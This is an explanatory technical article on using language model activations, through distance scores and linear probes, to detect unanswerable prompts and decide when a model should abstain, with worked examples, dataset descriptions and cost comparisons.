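# Label-free distance scores and supervised probes on language model activations for deciding when to abstain

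## When should a language model abstain, and what can its activations tell us?

A language model abstains when, instead of answering, it declines, says it can't answer the question, or asks for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out, so a model that names a dose is in effect making up the weight.

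Language models often answer questions when they should abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, larger models were barely more reliable at abstaining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Some reasoning models wrote out their doubts and then gave a definite answer anyway. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But other researchers have reported a similar gap between what a model computes and what it writes. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) could tell answerable from unanswerable questions by looking at the internal state of models that tried to answer both. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same pattern in reasoning models given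 unsolvable problems.

If the internal state carries that information, a simple calculation on it might show when the model should abstain. The two main methods are distance scores and probes. A distance score measures how far a prompt's internal state lies from those of a chosen reference set of prompts, and it needs no examples of unanswerable prompts. A probe is a linear classifier trained on prompts labelled answerable or unanswerable.

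### From activation to decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation or hidden state, which typically contains several thousand numbers. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) indexes activations by layer and token position. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 4,000 activations, so computing a score requires choosing one layer and position or averaging over several.

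Researchers usually read the activation at the last token of the prompt. In most of these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the text before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, run the model once over the prompt without generating anything and store the last token's activation at every layer. Lavi and colleagues use activations at the formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply, and their procedure selected layers near the middle of the model. Slobodkin and colleagues use the final layer's activation at the first token of the reply.

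The main alternative, averaging over tokens, gives every word of a long passage the same weight as the last word of the question, which may dilute the detail that determines whether the question can be answered. Slobodkin and colleagues found that averaging over the reply's tokens worked less well than using only the first one, but this is only indirect evidence about averaging over a prompt.

A score turns the chosen activation h into a single number s(h), with higher values favouring abstention. The model abstains if s(h) is above a threshold τ and answers otherwise. This rule predates the interest in activations. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had reading-comprehension systems abstain whenever their predicted probability that a question was unanswerable passed a threshold tuned on separate data.

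### Why a prompt may be unanswerable

Sometimes a question omits information needed to answer it. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the task is to find their total. The total can't be calculated because the problem gives no way to determine Eric's score. In other cases, the question is complete but the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, one question used by Rajpurkar and colleagues asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, but the passage mentions the treaty without naming it.

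Other questions have no known answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes "Are we alone in the universe", and *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) asks which stock will perform best over the next ten years. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from questions with missing context by whether more detail from the user would make them answerable, as the dog's weight would for the question about the dose. No such detail would settle whether we are alone.

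A question can also rest on a false premise. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", from *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), wrongly assumes that power plants store current. Or a question can ask about something that does not exist, such as the capital of an invented country. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) built a small test set by putting invented and real countries into the same ordinary factual questions.

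These kinds overlap. A question about an invented country also has a false premise, namely that the country exists. The kinds also call for different replies. The model might need to ask for Eric's score, point out that the passage does not name the treaty, or correct a mistake about power plants. Yu and colleagues argue that a correction is itself an answer, so "unanswerable" is a slightly misleading label for questions with false premises. A score that indicates only whether to abstain does not determine which of these replies to give.

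The most common reason for a bad answer, which none of the above covers, is that the model gets an answerable question wrong. For example, a particular model may answer a history question incorrectly even though the correct answer is well documented.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on activations and abstention comes from eight datasets. Five appeared above: SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar and colleagues), UMWP (Sun and colleagues), SelfAware (Yin and colleagues), KUQ (Amayuelas and colleagues) and CREPE. The other three are listed below.

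- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), has questions that take two to four steps, such as who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Each question comes once with sufficient passages and once with the answer to one step missing from them.
- Natural Questions, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. Annotators found a passage that answered the query for 49% of them.
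- SUM, by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, consists of competition mathematics problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model edited to make them unanswerable. One edit replaces the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers".

| Dataset | Main reason for abstaining | Unanswerable prompts | Answerable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Passage lacks the answer | 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable | Earlier SQuAD questions |
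| MuSiQue | Passages lack one step | About 25,000 questions with insufficient passages | The same questions with sufficient passages |
| Natural Questions, as Slobodkin and colleagues adapted it | Passage lacks the answer | Queries with a similar but unhelpful paragraph | Queries with the paragraph that answers them |
| SUM | Question lacks or blurs a condition | Edited competition problems | The original problems |
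| UMWP | Question lacks or blurs a condition | 2,600 edited school word problems | 2,600 school word problems |
| SelfAware | Nobody knows, or it is a matter of taste | 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora | 2,337 questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA |
| KUQ | Nobody knows | 3,437 questions by crowdworkers | 3,447 questions from the same three sets |
| CREPE | False premise | About 2,200 Reddit questions | About 6,300 questions from the same forum |

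The column of main reasons is a simplification. About a tenth of UMWP's unanswerable problems have impossible conditions rather than a missing quantity. For example, one asks how many triangles of zero height fit in a square. About 15% of KUQ's unknown questions contain a false assumption, and Kamiński and colleagues exclude these when they use KUQ to study what nobody knows.

The labels contain errors too. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 93% of a sample of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to be truly unanswerable, and Song and colleagues found about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct in a manual check. Even a perfect detector would therefore not score perfectly on the unchecked data. In the datasets with passages, "unanswerable" means unanswerable from the passage. A model may well have learned in training that Hifikepunye Pohamba was Namibia's second president. If it gives that answer when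 the passages don't contain it, the answer is true but still counts as a failure to abstain.

### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and wrongly answered

The Namibia case shows how easily an unanswerable prompt can be confused with a wrongly answered one, and distance scores add a third category, the unfamiliar prompt. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the standard term "out-of-distribution" for inputs that differ significantly from a model's training data. That definition is hard to apply to a language model, whose training text covers a large part of the web, so here a prompt counts as unfamiliar if it is unlike the prompts in a chosen reference set. A prompt is unanswerable if the right response is to abstain, and wrongly answered if it has a right answer and the model gives a different one.

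Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose the reference set consists of school word problems.

- **Unfamiliar only.** "Can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", a query from Natural Questions, looks nothing like a word problem. It has an answer (no), and suppose the model gives it.
- **Unanswerable only.** The problem about Samanta, Mark and Eric would fit straight into the reference set. It has no correct total, so a model that offers one has failed to abstain, which is a different error from missing a right answer.
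- **Wrongly answered only.** Add the sentence "Eric has 6 points" to the same problem. Mark then has 9, Samanta has 17, and the total is 32. A model that reads "50% more than" as "50% of" gives Mark 3 and Samanta 11, and reports 20.

The properties also depend on different things. Unfamiliarity depends on the reference set, so the airplane question would be ordinary if the set contained search queries instead of word problems. Unanswerability depends on the prompt and on what people know, but not on the model. Whether an answer is wrong does depend on the model, since another model may get the correct answer, 32.

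A distance score is even less direct, because it compares activations, not the prompts themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distance methods in general have this problem, because they test whether an input's features are far from those of the training inputs, and an input from a different source can have typical features.

A score that detects unanswerable questions perfectly can still leave most of a model's errors in place, because models also get many answerable questions wrong. Wagner sorted SelfAware questions into correctly answered, wrongly answered and unanswerable for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. If the best of them abstained on exactly the unanswerable questions, 58% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. Wagner checked answers against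 a list of accepted wordings, which may have missed some correct ones, and stronger models would presumably do better.

### Measuring a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of how well a score separates the two classes. The curve shows a classifier's performance at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random unanswerable prompt scores higher than a random answerable one. Suppose the unanswerable questions about the dog's dose and the 1937 treaty score 0.9 and 0.4, while the answerable prompts, the completed problem about Eric and the airplane question, score 0.6 and 0.1. The unanswerable prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except the treaty question and the completed problem, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, perfect separation gives 1, and a value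 below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank prompts in the wrong order.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves it at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would then make the system abstain on everything. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a given threshold works, and evaluating one also requires its coverage, the share of prompts that the system answers. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the system answers the treaty and airplane questions, so coverage is 50%, but it should have abstained on the treaty question. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it do so, but coverage falls to 25%, and the solvable problem about Eric still gets no answer. Wagner also reports the share of a model's correct answers that the system still gives when the rule is applied, which is closer to what a user loses when a system abstains too much.

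A probe's results also depend on where the test prompts come from. To test a probe within a dataset, Kamiński and colleagues split the labelled prompts into five parts, fit the probe on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. To test transfer, they apply the fitted probe to the whole of another dataset without refitting it. The two tests can give very different results. A probe fitted on SelfAware might do well on unseen SelfAware questions by detecting the style of Quora questions. That would not help on MuSiQue, where the same question appears in both classes and only the passages differ. It could still help on KUQ, whose answerable questions come from the same three sources as SelfAware's, so success on KUQ is weaker evidence than success on MuSiQue that the probe detects something related to answerability.

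## How are the distance scores and the probe computed?

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but an example with two can show how each score is computed from an activation h. Suppose four familiar prompts have the activations (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). Their mean is (0, 0), and their variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. A new prompt A has activation (3, 0), and a new prompt B has activation (0, 1.5). In straight-line distance, A is twice as far from the mean as B.

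### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance doesn't account for how much familiar prompts vary in each direction. Every reference prompt in the example is 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate, so A's distance of 3 units is not very unusual. Along the second coordinate, the reference prompts stay within 0.5 units of the mean, so B's distance of 1.5 units is much more unusual. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance along each direction relative to the reference set's spread in that direction.

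1. Run the model on n reference prompts and store their activations h₁, …, hₙ.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix S = (1/n) ∑ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ. The diagonal of S contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together.
3. For a new prompt, compute D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ).

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the example, step 3 amounts to dividing each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance and adding the results. A scores 3²/4 = 2.25 and B scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so B now counts as the less familiar prompt. D is the squared distance, but taking the square root would not change the order of the prompts.

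If the reference activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, D(h) equals −2 times the logarithm of the probability density at h, plus a constant. Under that assumption, a familiar prompt is about 29 times as likely to land near A as near B.

The distance dates from 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the activations of image classifiers to detect unfamiliar images. Because the images came in classes, such as cats and trucks, a separate mean was computed for each class, along with one covariance matrix for all of them. An image's score was its distance to the closest class mean.

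Text prompts usually have no such classes, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted a single mean and covariance to all the reference inputs. The reference set was 10,000 BBC articles for their summarisation model and 100,000 sentence pairs for their translation model. For each input, they averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens. They also computed a second distance from the activations of the model's output, but this is available only after the model has written something, so it can't help decide in advance whether the model should answer.

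### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Some directions vary a lot in any collection of text, perhaps because they track the length or formality of a prompt. A prompt can be far out along such a direction without being unlike the reference set in any way that matters. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) looked at why the plain distance often fails on inputs that are only slightly different from the reference set, and proposed subtracting a second distance:

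R(h) = D(h) − D₀(h)

D₀ is the Mahalanobis distance to a broad background set, computed with that set's mean and covariance. The 2021 version, for classifiers, used the training data from all classes together as the background. Ren and colleagues instead used general web text: a large English collection called C4 for summarisation, and English–French sentence pairs for translation. Results were similar when they replaced the sentence pairs with single sentences from C4.

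Suppose the background prompts in this example have mean (0, 1) and variances 4 and 1. Then D₀(A) = 9/4 + 1/1 = 3.25 and D₀(B) = 0.5²/1 = 0.25, which gives R(A) = 2.25 − 3.25 = −1 and R(B) = 9 − 0.25 = 8.75. A negative value means that the prompt is closer to the reference set than to the background, relative to how much each set varies.

The first coordinate cancels out because the two sets have the same mean and variance along it. A prompt at (20, 0) would therefore also get −1, even though its plain Mahalanobis distance is 100. Relative distance measures whether a prompt looks more like the reference set than like text in general, so it can miss a prompt that is unlike both.

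The formula for R leaves out a constant that depends on how widely each set spreads, so the sign of R doesn't show exactly which set is more likely to produce a prompt. In the example, the two Gaussians are equally dense where R is log 4, or about 1.39, rather than zero. The user therefore still has to choose a threshold. Subtracting plain distances instead of squared ones can also change the order of the prompts.

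Both Mahalanobis scores need a covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and is hard to estimate from a few thousand prompts. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this difficulty as a weakness of the relative Mahalanobis score.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

A single mean and covariance describe the reference set as one cloud, even if it consists of two separate groups, such as school word problems and search queries. In the example, if the four reference prompts were instead at (4, 0.5), (4, −0.5), (−4, 0.5) and (−4, −0.5), they would form clusters around (4, 0) and (−4, 0). The mean would still be (0, 0), but no reference prompt would be near it. A new prompt at (0, 0) would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible score, while a prompt at (4, 0), in the middle of a cluster, would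 have a distance of 16/16 = 1 and so count as less familiar.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by dropping the mean. It measures the distance from h to every reference activation, sorts the results, and uses the k-th smallest as the score:

N(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference activation. With k = 1, the prompt in the gap scores 4.03 and the prompt in the middle of the cluster scores 0.5, which is the sensible order. With the original four reference prompts, A scores 1.12 and B scores 2.24, so in that case nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance agree.

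Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind UMWP, introduced the method for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They did so partly because the activations they examined failed a statistical test for being Gaussian. Ren and colleagues later used the same method in a comparison on summarisation.

The user has to choose k. With k = 1, a single odd reference prompt can make everything around it look familiar. A large k prevents this but works badly when a cluster has fewer than k members. In the example with k = 3, the third-closest reference prompt to (4, 0) is in the other cluster, 8.02 units away, while the third-closest to (0, 0) is only 4.03 units away, so the prompt in the gap again looks more familiar. Sun and colleagues used values from 50 to 1,000 depending on the dataset, and lowered k in proportion when they kept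 only a sample of the reference images. Ren and colleagues used 1,000, the value from the image experiments. They acknowledged that another value might work better for text, but finding it would have required a separate validation set.

The other choice is whether to rescale activations. Sun and colleagues divided each vector by its length before measuring distances and found this critical. In their image networks, familiar images tended to have longer vectors, so two familiar images could be far apart just because both vectors were long. Rescaling removes that problem but also discards the information in the length. For example, a prompt at (0.5, 0), deep in the gap between the clusters, and the cluster centre at (4, 0) both become (1, 0) after rescaling, so they get identical scores. A prompt at (0, 0) can't be rescaled at all, because its vector's length is zero. The two-cluster calculation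 above therefore uses raw distances.

Rescaling can also matter for Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that early work found this distance unstable on ImageNet, a very large image collection, and that later work resolved much of the problem by normalising the activations. That evidence is about image classifiers, so the best choice for a language model may differ.

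### The logistic probe

In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes to detect unanswerable questions. Researchers had long used probes to test what language models represent. For each of their three datasets, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a classifier on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable prompts and kept another 200 prompts for development.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has a weight for every coordinate, collected in a vector w, and one constant b. It converts their weighted sum into a probability that the prompt is unanswerable:

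p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training searches for the w and b that give high probabilities to the unanswerable prompts and low ones to the answerable prompts. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, writes out the quantity to minimise:

−(1/N) ∑ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

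The sum runs over N training prompts. For an abstention probe, yᵢ is 1 if prompt i is unanswerable and 0 if answerable. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because there are often more coordinates than training prompts. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate 800 prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Once the prompts are separated, larger weights make the correct predictions more confident, so training without a penalty would keep increasing the weights indefinitely.

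To work out the probe for the example, suppose the answerable prompts are distributed like the original reference set, with mean μ₀ = (0, 0). The unanswerable ones are centred on B, so μ₁ = (0, 1.5), and have the same covariance. If both groups are Gaussian and equally large, the best weights have a simple formula, which Ren and colleagues derive while showing that relative Mahalanobis distance can reduce to a linear classifier:

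w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The difference between the means is (0, 1.5). Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives w = (0/4, 1.5/0.25) = (0, 6), and the matching constant is b = −4.5. For A, the weighted sum is 6 × 0 − 4.5 = −4.5, which gives a 1% probability of being unanswerable. For B, it is 6 × 1.5 − 4.5 = 4.5, which gives 99%. The probability is 50% where the second coordinate is 0.75, halfway between the two means. The first coordinate has no effect because the two groups have the same mean along it.

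These are the weights that training would approach with very many prompts and no penalty. A penalty makes the weights smaller and makes the units of each coordinate matter, since a coordinate with a small spread, like the second one here, needs a large weight to have the same effect. Researchers therefore usually standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Kamiński and colleagues compute these means and standard deviations from the training prompts only and keep them fixed when they apply the probe to another dataset. Otherwise, information about the test prompts would leak into the probe.

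They choose the penalty strength by cross-validation within the training data, from values between 0.0001 and 100. Such values usually refer to C, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) defines C as one divided by the product of α and the number of training examples. For the same C, a larger training set therefore means a weaker penalty on the weights relative to the average error.

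Choosing C by results on the training dataset may not give the probe that works best on other data. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a probe for whether a model considers an answer correct worked best on other question formats with a somewhat stronger penalty than the one that worked best on the format it was trained on.

### The difference-in-means direction

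There is a simpler way to use the same labels. Average the activations of the unanswerable prompts, average those of the answerable prompts, and subtract:

v = (mean activation of unanswerable prompts) − (mean activation of answerable prompts)

The score is h·v/‖v‖, which measures how far h lies along the direction of v. It requires no training or penalty. In the example, v = (0, 1.5), so A scores 0 and B scores 1.5.

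Here v and the probe's weights point the same way only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose the unanswerable prompts were instead centred on (3, 1.5). The difference in means would be (3, 1.5), which gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. The probe's weights would be that difference divided by the variances, or (0.75, 6), which gives the second coordinate eight times the weight of the first. The difference in means would then rank A above B, and the probe would rank B above A. The probe gives less weight to the first coordinate because prompts of both kinds vary so much along it that a difference of 3 is weak evidence.

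Regularisation connects the two methods. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* notes that the probe's weights approach the direction of the difference in means as the penalty gets stronger. A very strong penalty keeps all weights close to zero, where the probe gives every prompt a probability of about 50%. From there, if the classes have equally many prompts, moving the weights towards the difference between the class means reduces the error fastest. If the activations are standardised first, the difference is between the standardised means.

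The subtraction gives a different v for every layer and token position. To choose between them, Lavi and colleagues steer the model (change its activations while it runs) and measure the effect on its output. They give the model questions with passages and prompt it to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

1. For every layer and every formatting token between the question and the reply, compute v from 1,200 labelled training prompts.
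2. Run the model on a separate set of validation prompts, and add v to the activation at the layer and position it came from. The later layers then continue from the altered activation.
3. Record the probability P that the model's next token is "un", the first piece of "unanswerable", and compute log(P/(1 − P)). This is about −1.4 if P is 20% and 1.4 if P is 80%.
4. Average the result over the validation prompts and keep the candidate with the highest average.

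For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this procedure selected layer 16 and the last token before the reply on all four datasets. For Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, it selected layer 26 or 27, and on one dataset it selected the fourth-to-last token. A new prompt's score is its projection onto the selected direction, which requires no further steering. The threshold corresponds to the point on the validation prompts' ROC curve closest to catching every unanswerable prompt without rejecting any answerable one.

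Steering is useful because it tests whether a direction affects what the model does. A direction might separate the training prompts only because the unanswerable ones contain certain words, and adding it to the activations would then probably do little to make the model abstain. But a direction could also score well just by making the token "un" more likely, without having much to do with whether the passage contains the answer. Steering also takes much more computation than fitting a probe. A model with 32 layers and four candidate positions has 128 candidate directions, and testing each on 800 prompts takes 102,400 runs.

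### What "label-free" leaves out

Distance scores are called label-free because fitting them takes no labelled prompts, but people still make several decisions that affect what the scores detect, and some of those use labels.

The choice of reference set matters most. Suppose a company uses its customers' prompts from last month. Some of them will have been unanswerable, and their activations will help define what counts as familiar, so similar prompts in future will get low distance scores. To remove them first, someone would have to identify them, which is the labelling the method was supposed to avoid.

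Some versions filter the reference set by whether the model answered correctly. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) had a model respond to a set of training prompts and kept only the activations from responses that passed a quality test, such as an exact match with the known answer. They reasoned that a language model's original training data is too large to use as a reference set, is usually not public, and may include parts on which the model does badly. *LPDS* (2026) similarly builds its reference set from only those rewritten versions of reasoning problems that the model solved. Neither method needs examples of unanswerable prompts, but both need correct answers or some other way to grade the model. Because their reference sets contain only successes, a high score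 suggests that the prompt or response is unlike those the model handled well.

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) class Mahalanobis scores as "training-based" rather than "unsupervised" because these scores need a separate dataset for fitting, unlike a score that uses only the probabilities of the words in a response. They set aside 1,000 examples for fitting in each of their four tasks.

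Both methods also require choosing which layers to use. For a probe, the labels can be used to make this choice. Kamiński and colleagues select, for each model, the layer with the highest average AUROC across their datasets. That choice is not very stable, since adding two datasets to their original four changed the layer in three of the six models, in one case from 20 to 29. This selection method isn't available without labels. Ren and colleagues used the final layer. Lee and colleagues combined the scores of several layers, using weights learned from validation examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained a regression on the distances from all layers to predict response quality, and they call that version of their method supervised.

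Pooling, the way the activations of several tokens are combined into one score, can matter as much. Suppose one prompt has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and another has two with (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both average to (0, 0), so a distance computed from the average is the same for both. *AP-OOD* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of averaging before measuring the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead compute a distance for each token of the response and then average the distances. With the variances of 4 and 0.25 from the earlier example, averaging the distances would give the first prompt a score of 1 and the second a score of 16. Using only the last token of the prompt also avoids the problem.

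Finally, the threshold can come from the reference set alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes doing this for nearest-neighbour distance by scoring every reference example and setting the threshold at the value that a chosen share of the scores, such as 5%, exceed. Each example's zero distance to itself should be excluded. With a 5% share, the system will answer about 95% of prompts that resemble the reference set. Measuring how many unanswerable prompts it catches still requires labelled prompts.

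### Labels, memory and computing

For a sense of the costs, consider a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates and a reference set of 10,000 prompts.

| Score | Data needed to fit it | Numbers to store | Multiplications per new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Reference set | About 17 million | About 17 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Reference set and background set | About 34 million | About 34 million |
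| Nearest neighbour | Reference set | About 41 million | About 41 million |
| Logistic probe | Labelled prompts of both kinds | 4,097 | 4,096 |
| Difference in means | Labelled prompts of both kinds | 4,096 | 4,096 |

At four bytes per number, the distance scores take up about 67 to 164 megabytes and the probes about 16 kilobytes. The Mahalanobis figures do not depend on the size of the reference set, because the mean and covariance summarise it. Nearest-neighbour distance stores every reference activation, so it would need about 1.6 gigabytes for 100,000 prompts. A smaller sample may be enough, since Sun and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet with 1% of the images. Even with all the images, searching for neighbours added only about 3 milliseconds per image.

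These computations are small compared with running the language model. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 800 billion multiplications to read a prompt of 100 tokens, about 20,000 times as many as the most expensive score in the table requires. All five scores can use the activations produced during that reading, which the model has to do anyway to answer. They require access to the activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally don't provide.

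The probe therefore takes more work than the distance scores mainly because it needs labels. Slobodkin and colleagues used 1,000 labelled prompts per dataset for training and development, Lavi and colleagues used 2,000, and Kamiński and colleagues used about 600 per dataset in total. These numbers are small, and the researchers could take the labels from existing datasets. For a new application, someone would have to find or write unanswerable prompts of the right kind.

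The answerability labels can be reused for a new model, because whether a prompt is answerable doesn't depend on the model. Every score still has to be fitted again, because the new model has different activations. The reference sets of Vazhentsev and colleagues, however, depend on which responses a particular model got right, so each new model has to answer the training prompts and have its responses graded.

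## Why can each score miss what the other detects?

A relative Mahalanobis score and a logistic probe both compare two groups of activations. They differ mainly in the second group, which is a broad background for the distance score and a set of unanswerable prompts for the probe.

### Two distances make a classifier

Suppose a prompt is equally likely to come from the reference set or from a second set, and both sets have Gaussian activations. As before, D(h) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the reference set, with mean μ and covariance S. Let D₂(h) be the squared distance to the second set, with mean μ₂ and covariance S₂. By Bayes' rule, the odds that h came from the second set equal the ratio of the two densities at h. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½ times the squared distance plus a constant, so

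log-odds = log p₂(h) − log p(h) = ½[D(h) − D₂(h)] + ½ log(|S|/|S₂|)

where |S| is the determinant of S, which measures how widely the set spreads. If the second set is general web text, the expression in square brackets is the relative Mahalanobis score R(h). In the earlier example, R was −1 for prompt A and 8.75 for prompt B. The formula turns these into a 23% probability that A came from the background and a 98% probability that B did.

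Ren and colleagues, whose derivation this is, then assume that the two sets have the same covariance. Multiplying out both distances gives

D(h) = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μᵀS⁻¹h + μᵀS⁻¹μ

D₂(h) = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ₂ᵀS⁻¹h + μ₂ᵀS⁻¹μ₂

The term hᵀS⁻¹h is the only one that squares the activation, and it cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other:

½[D(h) − D₂(h)] = (μ₂ − μ)ᵀS⁻¹h + constant

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, with weights w = S⁻¹(μ₂ − μ). If the reference set contains the answerable prompts and the second set the unanswerable ones, these are the probe's weights from the previous section. If the two sets have unequal covariances, the squared term remains and the boundary between the sets is curved.

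The choice of the second set matters much more than the form of the calculation. Suppose the unanswerable prompts in the earlier example were centred on A, at (3, 0). A probe would put all its weight on the first coordinate and separate them fairly well from the answerable prompts. But that coordinate cancels out of R, so R is −1 at both A and (0, 0), the most typical reference prompt.

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate BBC articles from web text. It detected unfamiliar articles better than relative Mahalanobis distance did, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.828 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This classifier has the same form as a probe, but it was not trained on unanswerable prompts, so a high score means only that a text resembles the web text more than the BBC articles.

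Plain Mahalanobis distance has no second set, so in effect it compares the reference set with a distribution that is equally dense everywhere. The squared term therefore stays, and a deviation in any direction raises the score. Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *ALIEN*, describe Mahalanobis distance with several classes as very close to a linear layer followed by a soft minimum. This is right for comparing the classes, since the squared term is the same for all of them, but not for the distance itself, where that term makes up most of the score.

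### One shifted coordinate among 4,096

Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for answerable prompts. The distribution for unanswerable prompts is the same, except that the first coordinate has mean 3.

For a probe that reads only the first coordinate, values are centred on 3 for unanswerable prompts and 0 for answerable ones. The value for a random unanswerable prompt minus the value for a random answerable one has mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

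The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of all 4,096 squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2 among answerable prompts, so their squared distances average 4,096 with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. For unanswerable prompts, the average is higher by 3² = 9. If we subtract the squared distance of a random answerable prompt from that of a random unanswerable one, the difference has mean 9 and a standard deviation of about 128, so the AUROC is about Φ(9/128) = 0.53.

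The distance does contain the signal, but the random variation of the other 4,095 coordinates hides it. With only the first coordinate, the distance would reach 0.97, slightly less than the probe because squaring treats −3 and 3 alike. With 100 coordinates it would reach about 0.67. In general, if the squared shifts add up to λ across d coordinates, the AUROC is approximately

Φ(λ / (2√(d + λ)))

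By this formula, the first coordinate would have to shift by about 17 standard deviations, instead of 3, for the distance score to match the probe's 0.98.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* simulates the same effect with 1,024 coordinates, placing the unfamiliar inputs 8 standard deviations from the nearest class along one of them. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.83, and the paper reports 0.8313. Relative Mahalanobis distance separated the inputs perfectly because the background set matched the classes in the other 1,023 coordinates, so subtracting the background distance cancelled their contribution.

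The subtraction helps only if the background differs from the reference set in the coordinates relevant to abstaining. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, suppose the background has ten times the variance in the first coordinate and is otherwise identical to the reference set. Then R is 0.9 times the first coordinate squared, and its AUROC is 0.97. If the background also matches the reference set in the first coordinate, R is zero for every prompt. If the background varies more in hundreds of coordinates that track topic and style, the noise from those coordinates stays in the score.

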